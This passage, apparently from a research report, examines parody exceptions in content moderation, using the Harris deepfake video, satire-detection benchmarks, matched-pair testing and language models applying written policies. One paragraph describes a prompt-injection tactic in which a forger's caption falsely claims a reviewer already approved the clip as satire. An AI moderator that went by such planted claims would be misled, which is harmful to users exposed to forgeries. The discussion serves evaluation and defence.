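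In its comment on the Magyar case, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) argued that even obviously synthetic or clearly labeled content can reinforce a political narrative. If so, a better-worded exception won't help, because a rule against deception doesn't address a video's influence on viewers who know it is fake.

### X's rules for parody accounts

A rule based on labels avoids most questions about intention and belief. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy allows accounts that depict another person or organisation if they meet four requirements. The account must carry X's label for parody, commentary and fan accounts. It can't use the same profile picture as the person or organisation it depicts. It must also have a word such as "parody" or "fake" at the start of its name, and another in its profile description. Social Media Today reported that the requirements for names and pictures took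 effect on 10 April 2025.

These conditions are easy to check. An account called "Parody Elon Musk" meets the naming requirement, but "Elon Musk (parody)" doesn't, because "parody" comes at the end. Two moderators with different senses of humour should reach the same answer, and a simple program could do much of the checking.

X says that account holders choose the label themselves in their settings, so a deceiver can add it as easily as a satirist can. If a rule requires only that a notice be present, the deceiver can comply without faking anything. The notice protects viewers only if they read it, so the rule has to specify its position and size. X's requirement to put the labelling word at the start of the account name helps with this. X also allows these accounts "only if the purpose is to discuss, satirize or share information", so the label doesn't permit an account to run scams.

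An obvious parody still breaks a labelling rule if it lacks the right words. In January 2019 Twitter (now X) suspended BetosBlog, an account that parodied the US politician Beto O'Rourke. It returned as BetosFakeBlog. The digital rights group EFF argued in *Beto O’Rourke Parody Account Suspended Until It Adds the Word ‘Fake’* that parody often gets its power from a moment of confusion, and that constant reminders weaken it. This conflicts with the European fact-checkers' view that labels and humour are compatible. Both could be right about different jokes. A caricature can withstand a label more easily than a deadpan imitation that depends on the reader getting the joke late.

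A platform could attach notices itself so that posters can't leave them off. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* that X is testing automated labels that describe whether and how someone used AI in a post. Creators would get an explanation and more chance to dispute mistakes. But honest and deceptive copies of the same AI-made content would both carry these labels, so an exception for parody can't depend on them alone.

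### The Harris video under the three wordings

The table shows how the three wordings apply to Kohls's marked post, Musk's unmarked one and an invented third. In the third, a forger tells voters the video is a leaked advertisement and adds "parody" at the end of a long caption, where few people will see it.

| Condition for the exception | Kohls's post | Musk's post | Forger's post |
|---|---|---|---|
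| The poster means it as humour or comment | Exempt | Unclear | Not exempt, if the moderator discovers the purpose |
| Viewers will recognise it as fake | Probably exempt | Disputed | Probably not exempt |
| The post carries a parody notice | Exempt if a caption is enough | Not exempt | Exempt unless the notice must be prominent |

Under the purpose test, the best evidence of Musk's intent when he posted the video is his laughing emoji. He later replied to California's governor that "Parody is legal in America", according to Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole* (2024), but by then people were already criticising the post. The emoji doesn't show whether he expected anyone to believe the video. Musk is exempt if the moderator must prove he intended to deceive, but probably not if Musk must prove he was joking.

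The audience test resembles X's satire exception at the time, which didn't cover posts that caused "significant confusion". X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) didn't define "significant", so a moderator's decision could depend on whether they considered the percentage or the number of people confused. If 1% of the 130 million views of Musk's post ended in belief, that would be a small share but still 1.3 million views. Experts disagreed about whether most viewers would be fooled, but even agreeing that most would not be fooled wouldn't have settled the case.

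X has since changed the wording. Its 2025 policy forbids harmful or widely confusing altered media "shared as authentic" and allows people to share such media in "non-deceptive ways". It doesn't specifically mention satire. Musk would have a stronger defence under the new wording because his caption, "This is amazing", doesn't claim that the video is real, unless a moderator decided that posting a realistic fake without saying it is fake presents it as authentic.

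The Commission's version would separate Kohls from Musk for another reason. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to content from before August 2026, but suppose Kohls made the same video today. The duty would apply only if he were using AI professionally, which can include an individual who regularly earns money from the activity, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The cloned voice and real campaign footage would probably make the video a deepfake for some foreseeable viewers. Its title and absurd confessions would support calling it evidently satirical, although a strict reader might object that it looks like a real advertisement and includes genuine clips.

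Musk would have no duty of disclosure under Article 50, because he only shared a file that someone else had made with AI. The European Commission encourages people who only distribute such content to preserve its markings, but the Act doesn't make them liable. Any notice on his post, the more widely viewed of the two, would therefore depend on X's own policy or the EU's separate law on large platforms.

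A label test gives the clearest answer for Musk. His post had no parody notice, so it gets no exemption, whatever he meant and whatever viewers believed. He could have met a simple label requirement by adding one word to his caption. Kohls's result depends on where the notice has to be. His caption would satisfy a rule that accepts a notice anywhere in the post, but probably not AB 2839, which based the required size of the notice on the other text in the video. X's parody-account rules wouldn't have applied to either post, because neither man's account posed as Harris.

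## Training and testing a classifier on satire and fake news

An operator can give a language model the wording of its exception, or it can train a classifier on posts that the exception does and doesn't cover. Researchers have trained many classifiers to recognise satire, and some report accuracies close to 90%. Where the developers got their examples and labels matters more than the type of model in determining whether one of these classifiers could classify the Harris video correctly.

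### How developers build a classifier

Ideally, several people would label each training example by reading the post with its caption and history, then applying the operator's rule. That is slow, so researchers often label by source instead, marking everything from The Onion as satire and everything from a newspaper as news. This gives them thousands of labels in an afternoon.

The developers then divide the examples into three sets, for training, validation and testing. Most recent work starts from a model such as BERT, which has already learned a lot about language from large amounts of general text. They add a final layer that produces a score, then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the labeled examples. They stop when results on the validation set no longer improve, and use the test set only to measure the finished classifier.

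Raising the threshold, the score above which the system acts, reduces false removals but increases missed deceptions. The best threshold depends on how common deception is among the posts, so one that works on a test set split evenly between satire and fake news may work badly on a platform.

Early satire detectors relied on clues that researchers chose by hand. In 2009, Burfoot and Baldwin used whether an article put a named person in an implausible situation. Rubin and colleagues added punctuation and absurdity as clues in 2016 and reached an F1 of about 0.87. From 2017, neural networks that learn their own clues largely replaced these systems.

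### WISE: ten models and 20,000 titles

Chhetri, Das and Chowdhury (2026), in *WISE*, compared ten fairly small language models on telling satire from fake news. They took 20,000 post titles from Fakeddit, a collection of over a million Reddit posts. Half of the titles were labeled satire, and the other half had labels that the researchers counted as fake news. The models received only the titles, which averaged 83 characters. The researchers trained and tested each model five times, holding out a different part of the data each time, and averaged the results (five-fold cross-validation).

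| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | ROC-AUC | Satire recognised | Fake news recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 33 million | 87.6% | 94.5% | 86.9% | 88.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 million | 87.4% | 95.4% | 92.2% | 82.6% |
| BERT-base | 110 million | 87.2% | 94.9% | 90.4% | 83.9% |
| DistilBERT | 66 million | 86.3% | 93.9% | 86.1% | 86.5% |
| TinyBERT | 4.4 million | 82.4% | 90.3% | 82.6% | 82.2% |

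ROC-AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a random fake-news title a higher fake-news score than a random satirical one. It doesn't depend on the threshold, and random guessing would get 50%.

MiniLM had the highest accuracy, but it led RoBERTa-base by only 0.22 percentage points, and RoBERTa-base's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across the five rounds. Their error rates are more useful to an operator choosing between them. RoBERTa-base mistook about 8% of satire for fake news and missed 17% of fake news, while MiniLM mistook 13% of satire and missed 12% of fake news. An operator that mainly wanted to avoid false removals would prefer RoBERTa-base at these settings, though raising MiniLM's threshold would also reduce its false removals.

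Even these error rates could cause many satirical posts to be wrongly removed on a platform where satire is much more common than fake news. Suppose 10,000 posts resemble the WISE titles, but 9,500 are satire and 500 are fake. MiniLM would catch about 441 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 1,243 satirical posts. Roughly three-quarters of the posts it flagged would be satire, even though its accuracy would be about 87%.

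### What the WISE labels mean

That calculation assumes the labels are correct. *r/Fakeddit* (Nakamura, Levy and Wang, 2019), which introduced the collection, gives every post the label of its subreddit, the Reddit forum it came from. The posts labeled satire come from forums for The Onion, the Irish site Waterford Whispers News, satire in general and fake album covers, and few people would object to that label.

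For the fake-news half, Chhetri and colleagues drew 5,000 titles from forums that Fakeddit labels "misleading content", which cover propaganda posters, made-up facts and clickbait headlines. The other 5,000 are comments from Photoshop Battles, where one user posts a real photograph and others reply with doctored versions. One of Fakeddit's examples is titled "three corgis larping at the beach". Many of these entries are closer to parody than to deception, because people who enter a photo-editing contest aren't trying to make anyone believe the picture. Chhetri and colleagues nevertheless describe both groups as intentionally deceptive.

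The models also received only the posts' titles, not the images. The label "manipulated content" describes an edit to an image, so a classifier without the image has to rely on how people in that forum write titles. Nakamura and colleagues removed capital letters, punctuation and obvious giveaways such as "PsBattle", but each forum's typical phrasing remained. Their own classifier, which used both images and text to sort posts into six categories, misclassified 3% of the Photoshop Battles items, compared with 33% of the satire.

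To check their labels, Nakamura and colleagues read ten posts from each forum and dropped any forum where a post didn't fit the theme. Two of them also labeled 150 posts by hand, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, which is moderate agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They took this as a sign that some posts fit more than one category.

WISE shows that a small model can tell which of two groups of Reddit forums a title came from about seven times in eight. Some of the features it uses may well be common to satire in general. But these scores don't show how well it would separate an honest joke from a lie, because the fake-news half of the data contains few clear examples of lying.

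### Learning the publisher instead of the purpose

Classifiers trained with source-based labels can learn to recognise the source. In *Adversarial Training for Satire Detection*, McHardy, Adel and Klinger (2019) trained a satire detector on nearly 330,000 German articles from four regular news sites and eleven satirical ones, then examined which words received the most weight in its decisions. In one satirical article, the model focused on "dpo", a joke on the name of the German news agency dpa that only the satirical site Der Postillon uses. This word helps the model recognise Der Postillon, but it would not help it detect satire published elsewhere.

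McHardy and colleagues tried to stop the model from relying on clues to the publisher. They added a second part that predicted the publisher, and trained the layers it shared with the satire classifier to make that prediction harder. The F1 for predicting the publisher fell from 49.3% to 39.5%, close to the 37.8% from always guessing the most common one. The F1 for satire fell only from 66.5% to 66.0%, which suggests that satire has features that don't depend on the publisher. However, the test articles came from the same 15 sites as the training articles, so the experiment doesn't show that the new model does better on an unfamiliar site. When McHardy and colleagues penalized the publisher clues more heavily, the F1 for satire fell to 56.6%, probably because some words are clues to both satire and the publisher.

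*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (Stöckl, 2018) tested a German detector on publishers that were absent from its training data. The detector reached 88.2% accuracy and an F1 of 76.3%, so some of what it had learned applied to new publishers, but an operator would still face many errors at that F1.

The problem is easier to measure in work on real and fake news, which has larger datasets. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular collection of about 45,000 articles. All the real articles come from Reuters, and the fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely score above 98% on this collection. Verma got a perfect score using only each article's subject label, because no label appears on both real and fake articles.

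Deleting the clues doesn't solve the problem. When Verma removed the subject field, the word "Reuters" and thousands of duplicate articles, the F1 fell only from 0.994 to 0.981. When he also deleted the 1,000 most telling words, it was still 0.926. The two groups of articles differ in style throughout, from how they attribute quotations to how they credit photographs. A developer who removes publishers' names and still gets a high score therefore can't conclude that the classifier has learned something better than these differences in style.

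New topics were harder for the classifiers. When Verma trained a classifier on political news and tested it on other subjects, F1 fell from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of the drop came from using the old threshold on a test set where only 12% of articles were fake, compared with 46% in the original. As a result, about 30% of the articles the classifier flagged were real. After Verma restored the original proportion of fakes, F1 recovered to 0.943. DistilBERT, one of the models in WISE, outperformed the simpler classifier on familiar topics, with an F1 of 0.999. On new topics it scored only 0.689 even with the proportions restored, a drop that its validation results had not indicated.

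Verma also tested the classifiers on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements rated by fact-checkers. The classifiers' ROC-AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than chance. The test was hard because the statements average 18 words and the training articles over 400, but a classifier that had learned to assess truth should have kept more of its performance.

Verma's study isn't about satire, and a satirical style may carry over between publishers better than falsehood does. But WISE has the same design weakness, because every forum in the test data was also in the training data. Chhetri and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply outside Reddit. An easy check would be to leave one forum, such as the one for The Onion, out of training and test the classifier on it.

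Source-based labels also make it hard to test whether context helps. The most obvious context to add to a Fakeddit title is the name of the forum, but the forum determines the label. A classifier given that name would get every label right, as Verma's did with the subject field, without learning how context changes the meaning of a post.

These datasets also seldom contain the same item under two labels. If every copy of a headline comes from The Onion, the dataset has no example of someone reposting it as news. Researchers usually delete duplicate texts because a classifier could otherwise score well by memorising articles that reappear in the test. In Verma's collection, 19% of the test articles appeared word for word in the training data before he removed the copies. But if the same text appears once as parody and once as deception, deleting the duplicate removes the comparison that matters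 for a parody exception.

### FanChuan: does context help?

Labeling each post by hand avoids some of these problems. In *FanChuan*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built four Chinese and three English datasets containing 21,210 online comments. The topics include Donald Trump, a video game championship and whether a groom should pay a bride price. Three annotators read background material, then labeled each comment as parody or not, and the majority decided. If they couldn't agree, the annotator who knew the topic best decided. An experienced annotator then rechecked every comment that the annotators had labeled as parody or that language models had flagged.

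"Fanchuan" is a Chinese term for posing as someone on the other side of an argument. Opponents of bride prices, for example, pretend to be supporters and advise women never to marry a man who earns less than a million a year. The writer may not want everyone to see through the act, so fanchuan doesn't quite fit parody as a moderation rule would define it. In FanChuan's dataset about a student's success in a maths competition, sceptics posed as her admirers and praised her absurdly to win people over to their side. Some of that could count as deception. FanChuan gives all of it one label, so it measures how well a system detects pretence, but not how well it distinguishes honest pretence from deception.

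Parody was hard to detect. It made up between 3% and 12% of the comments in each dataset, and most systems had F1 scores between 10% and 50%. Calling every comment parody would give an F1 of about 11% on the maths dataset, where GPT-4o scored 15.9% without extra context. The best system overall was Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google that Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned on each dataset. Its scores ranged from 16.8% to 55.6%. The highest was on the bride price dataset, which had only 84 parodies, about 25 of them in the test set, so a few comments could change the score a lot.

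The fine-tuned models also learned their training topic more than a general skill. Gemma trained on the bride-price comments scored 60% on that topic in a second experiment, and 0% on TikTok comments about Trump. Training on Reddit comments about Trump raised the TikTok score to 39.6%. The annotation was much more careful than Fakeddit's, but the classifiers still didn't carry over to other arguments.

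To test the effect of context, Zheng and colleagues gave eight systems background on the topic and, if there was one, the comment the author was replying to. The table lists F1 scores for six systems. The other two, which use simpler representations of words, each gained about two points on average.

| System | Average of seven datasets, no context | With context | TikTok comments on Trump, no context | With context |
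|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa classifier | 16.4% | 21.2% | 12.0% | 21.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 28.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.3% | 24.0% | 36.4% | 32.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 22.6% | 23.1% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.4% | 24.8% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20.6% | 18.0% | 27.7% | 18.7% |

Context improved the average scores of seven of the eight systems, usually only slightly, but it made all five language models worse on the TikTok comments. On the Reddit comments about Trump, GPT-4o improved from 37.3% to 45.2% with context, so the subject alone doesn't explain the drop on TikTok. The TikTok dataset has only 97 parodies, which makes its scores unstable, but a drop in all five models is hard to attribute to chance. An operator that adds context to a system should measure the effect on its own posts before relying on it. These language models date from 2024, and newer ones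 may use the same information better.

The experiment also leaves out much of the context that mattered with the Harris video. The systems didn't receive the author's earlier comments, any description of the account, or a parody label. FanChuan records who replied to whom, but Zheng and colleagues used those links only to classify users as supporters or opponents of something, partly because they lacked a suitable method for classifying individual comments that way. The benchmark doesn't show whether a commenter's history would help detect parody.

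A model can also label parody correctly for the wrong reason. In a small case study, four language models classified a comment about a scheme to make people drink more water. The comment repeated the Chinese word for "idea", which sounds like "dog shit". All four models labeled it parody, but none mentioned the pun in their explanations, which cited the repetition and exaggerated tone. They would presumably also label a sincere comment as parody if it was enthusiastic and repetitive.

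Some researchers generate their own posts because real ones are hard to label. Kasu, Biradar and Saumya (2025), in *Deceptive Humor*, wanted jokes based on false claims, but found real ones hard to label because an annotator would need to know both the claim and the commenter's intent. They had GPT-4o write 9,000 comments in nine languages and language mixes and rate how satirical each one was, which produced many labels with little effort. But nobody posted these comments to amuse or deceive anyone, so a classifier can't learn from the labels how people's purposes differ.

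### Satirical and sarcastic images

For pictures, the closest tests concern sarcasm and humour. *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Basnet, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven open models, without fine-tuning, could tell if a picture and its caption were sarcastic in combination. The best, Gemma 3, got 73% right on one dataset and 67% on another. About 56% of the second dataset is sarcastic, so always answering "yes" would have scored only about 11 points lower.

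This task does use captions, the kind of context that differed between Kohls's and Musk's posts. But each picture and its caption form a single item, and a model can often detect sarcasm from an obvious mismatch between the two, such as a bad view described as a great one. Musk's caption, "This is amazing", had no such mismatch with the video.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs*, tested newer models on several existing benchmarks. Qwen3.5-27B did best of the models at deciding whether an image was humorous, scoring 74.7% compared with 85% for people. Liang and colleagues warn that a model can get these labels right from recurring surface patterns without being able to explain the joke.

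Explaining a joke is a stricter test. In *SatireDecoder*, Jiang, Xue and colleagues (2025) had models explain uncaptioned satirical images, and three people judged each answer. They accepted 61% of the explanations from Qwen2.5-VL, and 71% after Jiang and colleagues had the model work through the objects and the scene before interpreting them. But every image in the test was satirical, so the test wouldn't penalize a model that interprets everything as satire. A system could also explain the political point of every line in the Harris video perfectly and still be unable to determine whether a particular poster was passing it off as real.

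### The matched-pair test

A direct test has to include the situation that these benchmarks leave out, in which the same artifact needs two different decisions. An operator can build one as follows:

1. Choose artifacts that people could plausibly use as either parody or deception, such as a realistic fake advertisement with no notice in the picture.
2. Put each artifact in two posts, one of which the rule allows as parody and one of which it forbids as deception. Keep the file identical and change the caption, the account or the label.
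3. Have several people apply the rule to each post without telling them that it belongs to a pair. Keep the pair only if they agree that one post should stay up and the other shouldn't.
4. Run the system on every post separately, with the threshold and the inputs it would have in normal use.
5. Count the pairs in which both decisions are right.

One pair could consist of the Harris video captioned "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" and the same video captioned "Leaked Harris ad, share before they delete it". To learn which kind of context affects the decisions, the operator should change only one thing at a time. Otherwise a system that relies entirely on the account's name could appear to be using the captions.

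Testing with matched pairs is related to using contrast sets, which Verma lists among the ways to detect shortcuts. Researchers make a contrast set by editing test items slightly so that the correct answer changes. In a matched pair, they keep the item the same and change its context, so a classifier cannot succeed by recognising a publisher's style in the file.

Suppose an operator tests its system on 400 pairs and gets these results:

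| Decision on the parody post | Decision on the deceptive post | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Block | 220 |
| Allow | Allow | 120 |
| Block | Block | 50 |
| Block | Allow | 10 |

The system allowed the parody in 340 of the 400 pairs (220 + 120), or 85%, and blocked the deception in 270 (220 + 50), or 67.5%. It made 610 correct decisions over all 800 posts, an accuracy of 76%. It got both posts right in only 220 pairs, or 55%, though an operator that saw only the other figures might think it handled three-quarters of the difficult cases.

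In 170 pairs, the system made the same decision both times even though the context had changed. One decision in each pair was right, but the system would have made it whatever the caption was. These pairs add 170 correct decisions to the accuracy figure and nothing to the pair score.

A system that ignores context and always gives the same answer to the same file gets exactly one post right in every pair, so it scores 50% on posts and 0% on pairs. Changing the threshold only changes which post it gets wrong.

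The threshold can matter for a system that uses context. If the system gives the parody a score of 0.2 for deception and the deceptive post 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 allows both, but a threshold of 0.3 allows only the parody. The operator should therefore look at the scores in the 120 pairs where the system allowed both posts. If the deceptive post usually has the higher score, a lower threshold may help, though it could also cause more false removals elsewhere. If the two scores are the same, the system needs better inputs or more training.

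A low pair score is also easier to interpret if the operator counts reversed pairs. A system that labels each post by coin toss will get both posts right in about a quarter of pairs, which looks better than the blind system's 0%, but it will also reverse about a quarter. Subtracting the reversed pairs from the fully correct ones gives roughly zero for both systems and 52.5% (210 of 400) for the system in the example. With 400 pairs, the margin of error on that system's 55% score is about 5 percentage points, so a rival that scored 57% wouldn't be clearly better.

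The choice of contexts can make the test too easy. If every honest post has a parody label and no deceptive one does, a program that searches for the word "parody" will get every pair right. Some of the deceptive posts should therefore carry a false or hidden label, like the forger's post with "parody" at the end of a long caption, and some honest ones should have no label but other clear signs of a joke. It also helps to include pairs in which the context changes but the correct decision doesn't, such as two honest parodies from accounts with different politics, because a system that treats them differently is responding to something it should ignore.

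The pair score doesn't predict how often a system will make mistakes on a platform, because people use most files in only one way. An operator still needs to test the system on a representative sample of posts to estimate its error rate. A high score on invented captions also wouldn't guarantee a high score on real ones, since test writers tend to make the purpose clear. Real reposts would make a more convincing test, but many would fail the third step. For example, Kohls's post and Musk's repost are an obvious candidate for a pair, but people still disagree about the correct decision on Musk's.

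## Asking a language model to apply a written exception

An operator with no training examples for its parody exception can give the written rule to a language model instead, an approach known as policy-as-prompt. It has four steps:

1. The operator writes the policy in ordinary prose, including the exception, and puts it in the prompt, the text that the model receives.
2. Its software adds the post. That can mean the file alone, or the file with its caption, the account's description and earlier posts.
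3. The prompt also tells the model to pick one decision from a short list, such as "allow", "label" or "remove", and usually to give reasons and name the clause that applies.
4. The model generates an answer, and the software acts on it or sends the post to a person.

No wording of the exception can make up for context that the operator leaves out at the second step.

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), by eight researchers at Spotify, compares this method with the older one of training a classifier on labeled posts. A change of policy can make the classifier's old labels wrong, and relabeling the posts is often impractical. An operator using a prompt can edit the text instead. For example, a platform that decided a parody notice must appear in the picture, not just in the caption, could start applying the new rule the same day.

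The older method has an advantage, though. If one annotator misreads the guidelines, thousands of other labels dilute the mistake, whereas a prompt has only one wording. Palla and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by giving GPT-4o-mini several versions of the same policy to apply to 2,115 requests that people had typed for a playlist. A version with sections and bullet points did best and a wordy one did worst. Two others, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate (78.9% and 79.0%) but made different mistakes. An operator that shortened its policy might therefore see no change in accuracy even though some posts got different decisions.

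Even text that has nothing to do with the rule can change a model's decisions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models judge 200 items with and without irrelevant metadata, such as headers and version strings, added to the policy. The additions flipped 2.5% of Gemini Flash's verdicts, 3.5% of Claude Haiku's, 5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's and 10.5% of GPT-5.4-mini's. Of the 43 flips, 35 went from safe to unsafe. If this also happened with a parody exception, a version number at the top of the policy would cause some parodies to be wrongly removed.

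A model's stated reasons help identify the clause it applied, but they are weak evidence that its decision is right. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compares vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, under the same policy. When two models disagreed about a post, they usually cited different parts of the policy. In disputes over whether a post was rude or safe, annotators agreed on which model had better support in the policy in 60% of cases, but they agreed on which model had made the better decision in only 40%.

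### What critics say a prompt leaves out

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that moderation has always involved more than applying written rules. Moderators discuss hard cases with each other, users appeal, and a community's idea of what is acceptable changes as a result. Putting the rules in a prompt leaves out this discussion. Neumann and colleagues also worry that communities will start rewriting their rules to suit the model. Palla and colleagues share this concern, since platforms may come to prefer simple rules that a model applies consistently. A parody exception is an obvious candidate for such rewriting, because "the satire must be evident to viewers" is hard to apply. An operator that wanted better test results could replace it with "the caption must contain the word parody", which a forger can satisfy.

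Another objection is that the model has instructions besides the platform's policy. Model developers give their own instructions priority over their customers' instructions, so a platform's exception may not take effect where the two conflict. Users can also try to influence the model through the post itself, which is known as prompt injection. For example, a forger could write in the caption that a reviewer has already approved the clip as satire.

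Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist people, because a model can't take responsibility for a decision. They argue for this but don't test it experimentally, and a platform could add some of what they find missing, such as an appeals process. The discussion of hard cases would be more difficult to replace. Palla and colleagues suggest collecting difficult real examples, including satire, and testing each new prompt on them, which would at least preserve the results of earlier discussions.

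### The reclaimed-slur audit

No one appears to have published a test of language models applying a written parody exception to the same file in different posts. The nearest attempt to automate such an exception comes from copyright law. In *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) built a system in which a language model compares two texts and assesses, among other things, whether one is a parody under the test the EU's Court of Justice set out in 2014. The system receives only the two texts, so it would treat an honest post and a deceptive repost alike. Their main findings concern how closely models imitate Dutch literary works, and they say legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement.

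Reclaimed slurs are a closer parallel. Members of a group sometimes use a slur for that group to express pride or friendship, while the same word from an outsider may be an attack. A rule against slurs therefore needs an exception for reclaimed use, which depends on the speaker much as a parody exception depends on the poster. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well eight systems distinguish reclaimed slurs from attacks.

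Chance and Chang used 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs: one racial, one anti-gay and one misogynistic. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post, assuming its author belonged to the group. By majority vote, about 59% of the uses were reclaimed and the rest derogatory. Four of the systems were general-purpose language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and WildChat, a smaller model. The other four were made for moderation: OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, Meta's LlamaGuard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard. They also included Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer that many platforms used and that is now being retired.

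Three of the moderation systems can't label a post "reclaimed" or "derogatory", so Chance and Chang counted a post as "derogatory" if the system flagged it as harmful. This is reasonable, but a system could flag a post containing a reclaimed slur because of something else in it. WildGuard's developers also designed it mainly for requests to chatbots, not social media.

The systems agreed poorly with the community labels, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. For the racial slur, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached only 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

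The systems made errors in both directions:

- **Permitted speech flagged.** WildGuard flagged all of the reclaimed posts and nearly all of the derogatory ones, for an accuracy of 37%. LlamaGuard 3 also flagged reclaimed uses of the racial and anti-gay slurs at high rates.
- **Abuse missed.** Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the misogynistic slur a hate score close to zero, although it often gave reclaimed uses raised scores.

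With scores like Omni-Moderation's, moving the threshold would only trade one kind of error for the other.

### What the definitions changed

Chance and Chang then tried a second prompt that defined reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as disparaging. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems. It fell for Llama 3.1 and WildChat because, given the definitions, they changed more right answers than wrong ones. LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard couldn't use the definitions because they apply fixed categories.

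The models' explanations changed more consistently. With the first prompt, the explanations mentioned emoji, hashtags and power relations, but with the second they mostly repeated the definitions' wording, whichever label the model had chosen. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the second prompt, became one of the most characteristic terms in explanations of why a post was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions changed how the models justified their decisions more than how they made them.

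Vocabulary and accuracy have no common scale, so "more" is partly a matter of judgment. An F1 gain of 0.27 is less impressive than it sounds because F1 is a generous measure here. A program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would score 0.74.

ShieldGemma's results show how an exception can appear to work better than it does. Chance and Chang added an actual exception to this system's hate-speech policy, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, one of the larger gains in the audit. The table gives the average change in ShieldGemma's estimated probability that a post broke the policy.

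| Slur | Reclaimed posts | Derogatory posts |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| Racial | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Misogynistic | −0.02 | −0.05 |

A good exception would lower the first column, for reclaimed posts, without changing the second, for derogatory posts, but this one lowered both. The two fell by nearly the same amount for the racial slur, and the derogatory column fell more for the misogynistic slur. ShieldGemma had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, so becoming more lenient with everything improved its score. Raising the threshold could have had a similar effect without any exception. An operator that added a parody clause and counted only false removals could wrongly conclude that the clause worked, because the count would fall even if the model had also become more lenient with forgeries.

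The experiment also has a flaw that makes the definitions harder to assess. The annotators assumed that each author belonged to the group, but only the second prompt, which also added the definitions, stated this assumption. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the added context about the speaker and not from better wording.

### How far slurs can stand in for parody

Slurs are a fair stand-in for part of the parody problem, since both exceptions depend on facts that the text may not contain. Chance and Chang expect similar failures with other language whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as friendly insults. Parody differs from slurs in several ways, some of which make the exception easier to apply and others harder.

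Each of the 300 posts appears only once, so the audit doesn't test the same post in different contexts. It repeats only individual words, and the text around a slur often suggests how the author meant it. Parody is harder to judge in a matched pair because the two files are identical and contain no such clue. On the other hand, a parodist can write "parody" in the caption, while people who use a reclaimed slur rarely say that they are doing so. Honest parody may therefore be easier to recognise if the operator includes captions.

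Developers also train safety models specifically to flag slurs. A fake campaign advertisement may contain no words that a model was trained to flag, so WildGuard's 100% false-removal rate doesn't predict how often a model would remove parody. A model might let nearly all parody through, along with the forgeries. The audit is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating error rates.

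### One text under three criteria

The matched-pair test changes the context around the same file, while Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, changed the rule applied to the same text. A model that applies the rule in its prompt should change its decision whenever the new rule requires it.

They used three rules. The appearance rule forbids text in which offensive or otherwise sensitive expressions are severe, repeated or dominant. The intention rule forbids text whose author endorses or encourages harmful behaviour, and the instruction rule forbids practical guidance for carrying it out. Asking a chatbot how to kill a person and get away with it breaks the intention rule but not the instruction rule, because the question contains no guidance. Llama 3.1 70B judged the question unsafe under both rules.

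The texts came from four existing collections of comments, posts and chatbot conversations. These collections had no separate labels for the three rules, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score every text on six features, such as how offensive its vocabulary was and how much the author distanced themselves from the subject. Fixed formulas then turned these scores into the answer treated as correct for each rule. Five people checked 200 of the texts, and their majority answer matched the formulas on 82% of texts for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for instructions. The labels are decent but imperfect, especially for appearance and intention, where pairs of annotators agreed on average only 70% and 71% of the time.

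The next table covers the texts for which the intention and instruction rules required different decisions. It gives the share of these texts for which each model got both decisions right.

| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 39% | 53% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25% | 34% | 47% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28% | 22% | 38% | 6% |
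| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 29% | 24% | 15% |

As with matched pairs, a model that ignored the rule would score zero, and random guessing would score about 25%. Most of these results are not far above 25%, and several are below it, because the models often gave the same answer under both rules. Ordinary benchmarks don't measure this problem, and GPT-5.2 matched ToxicChat's original labels 91% of the time.

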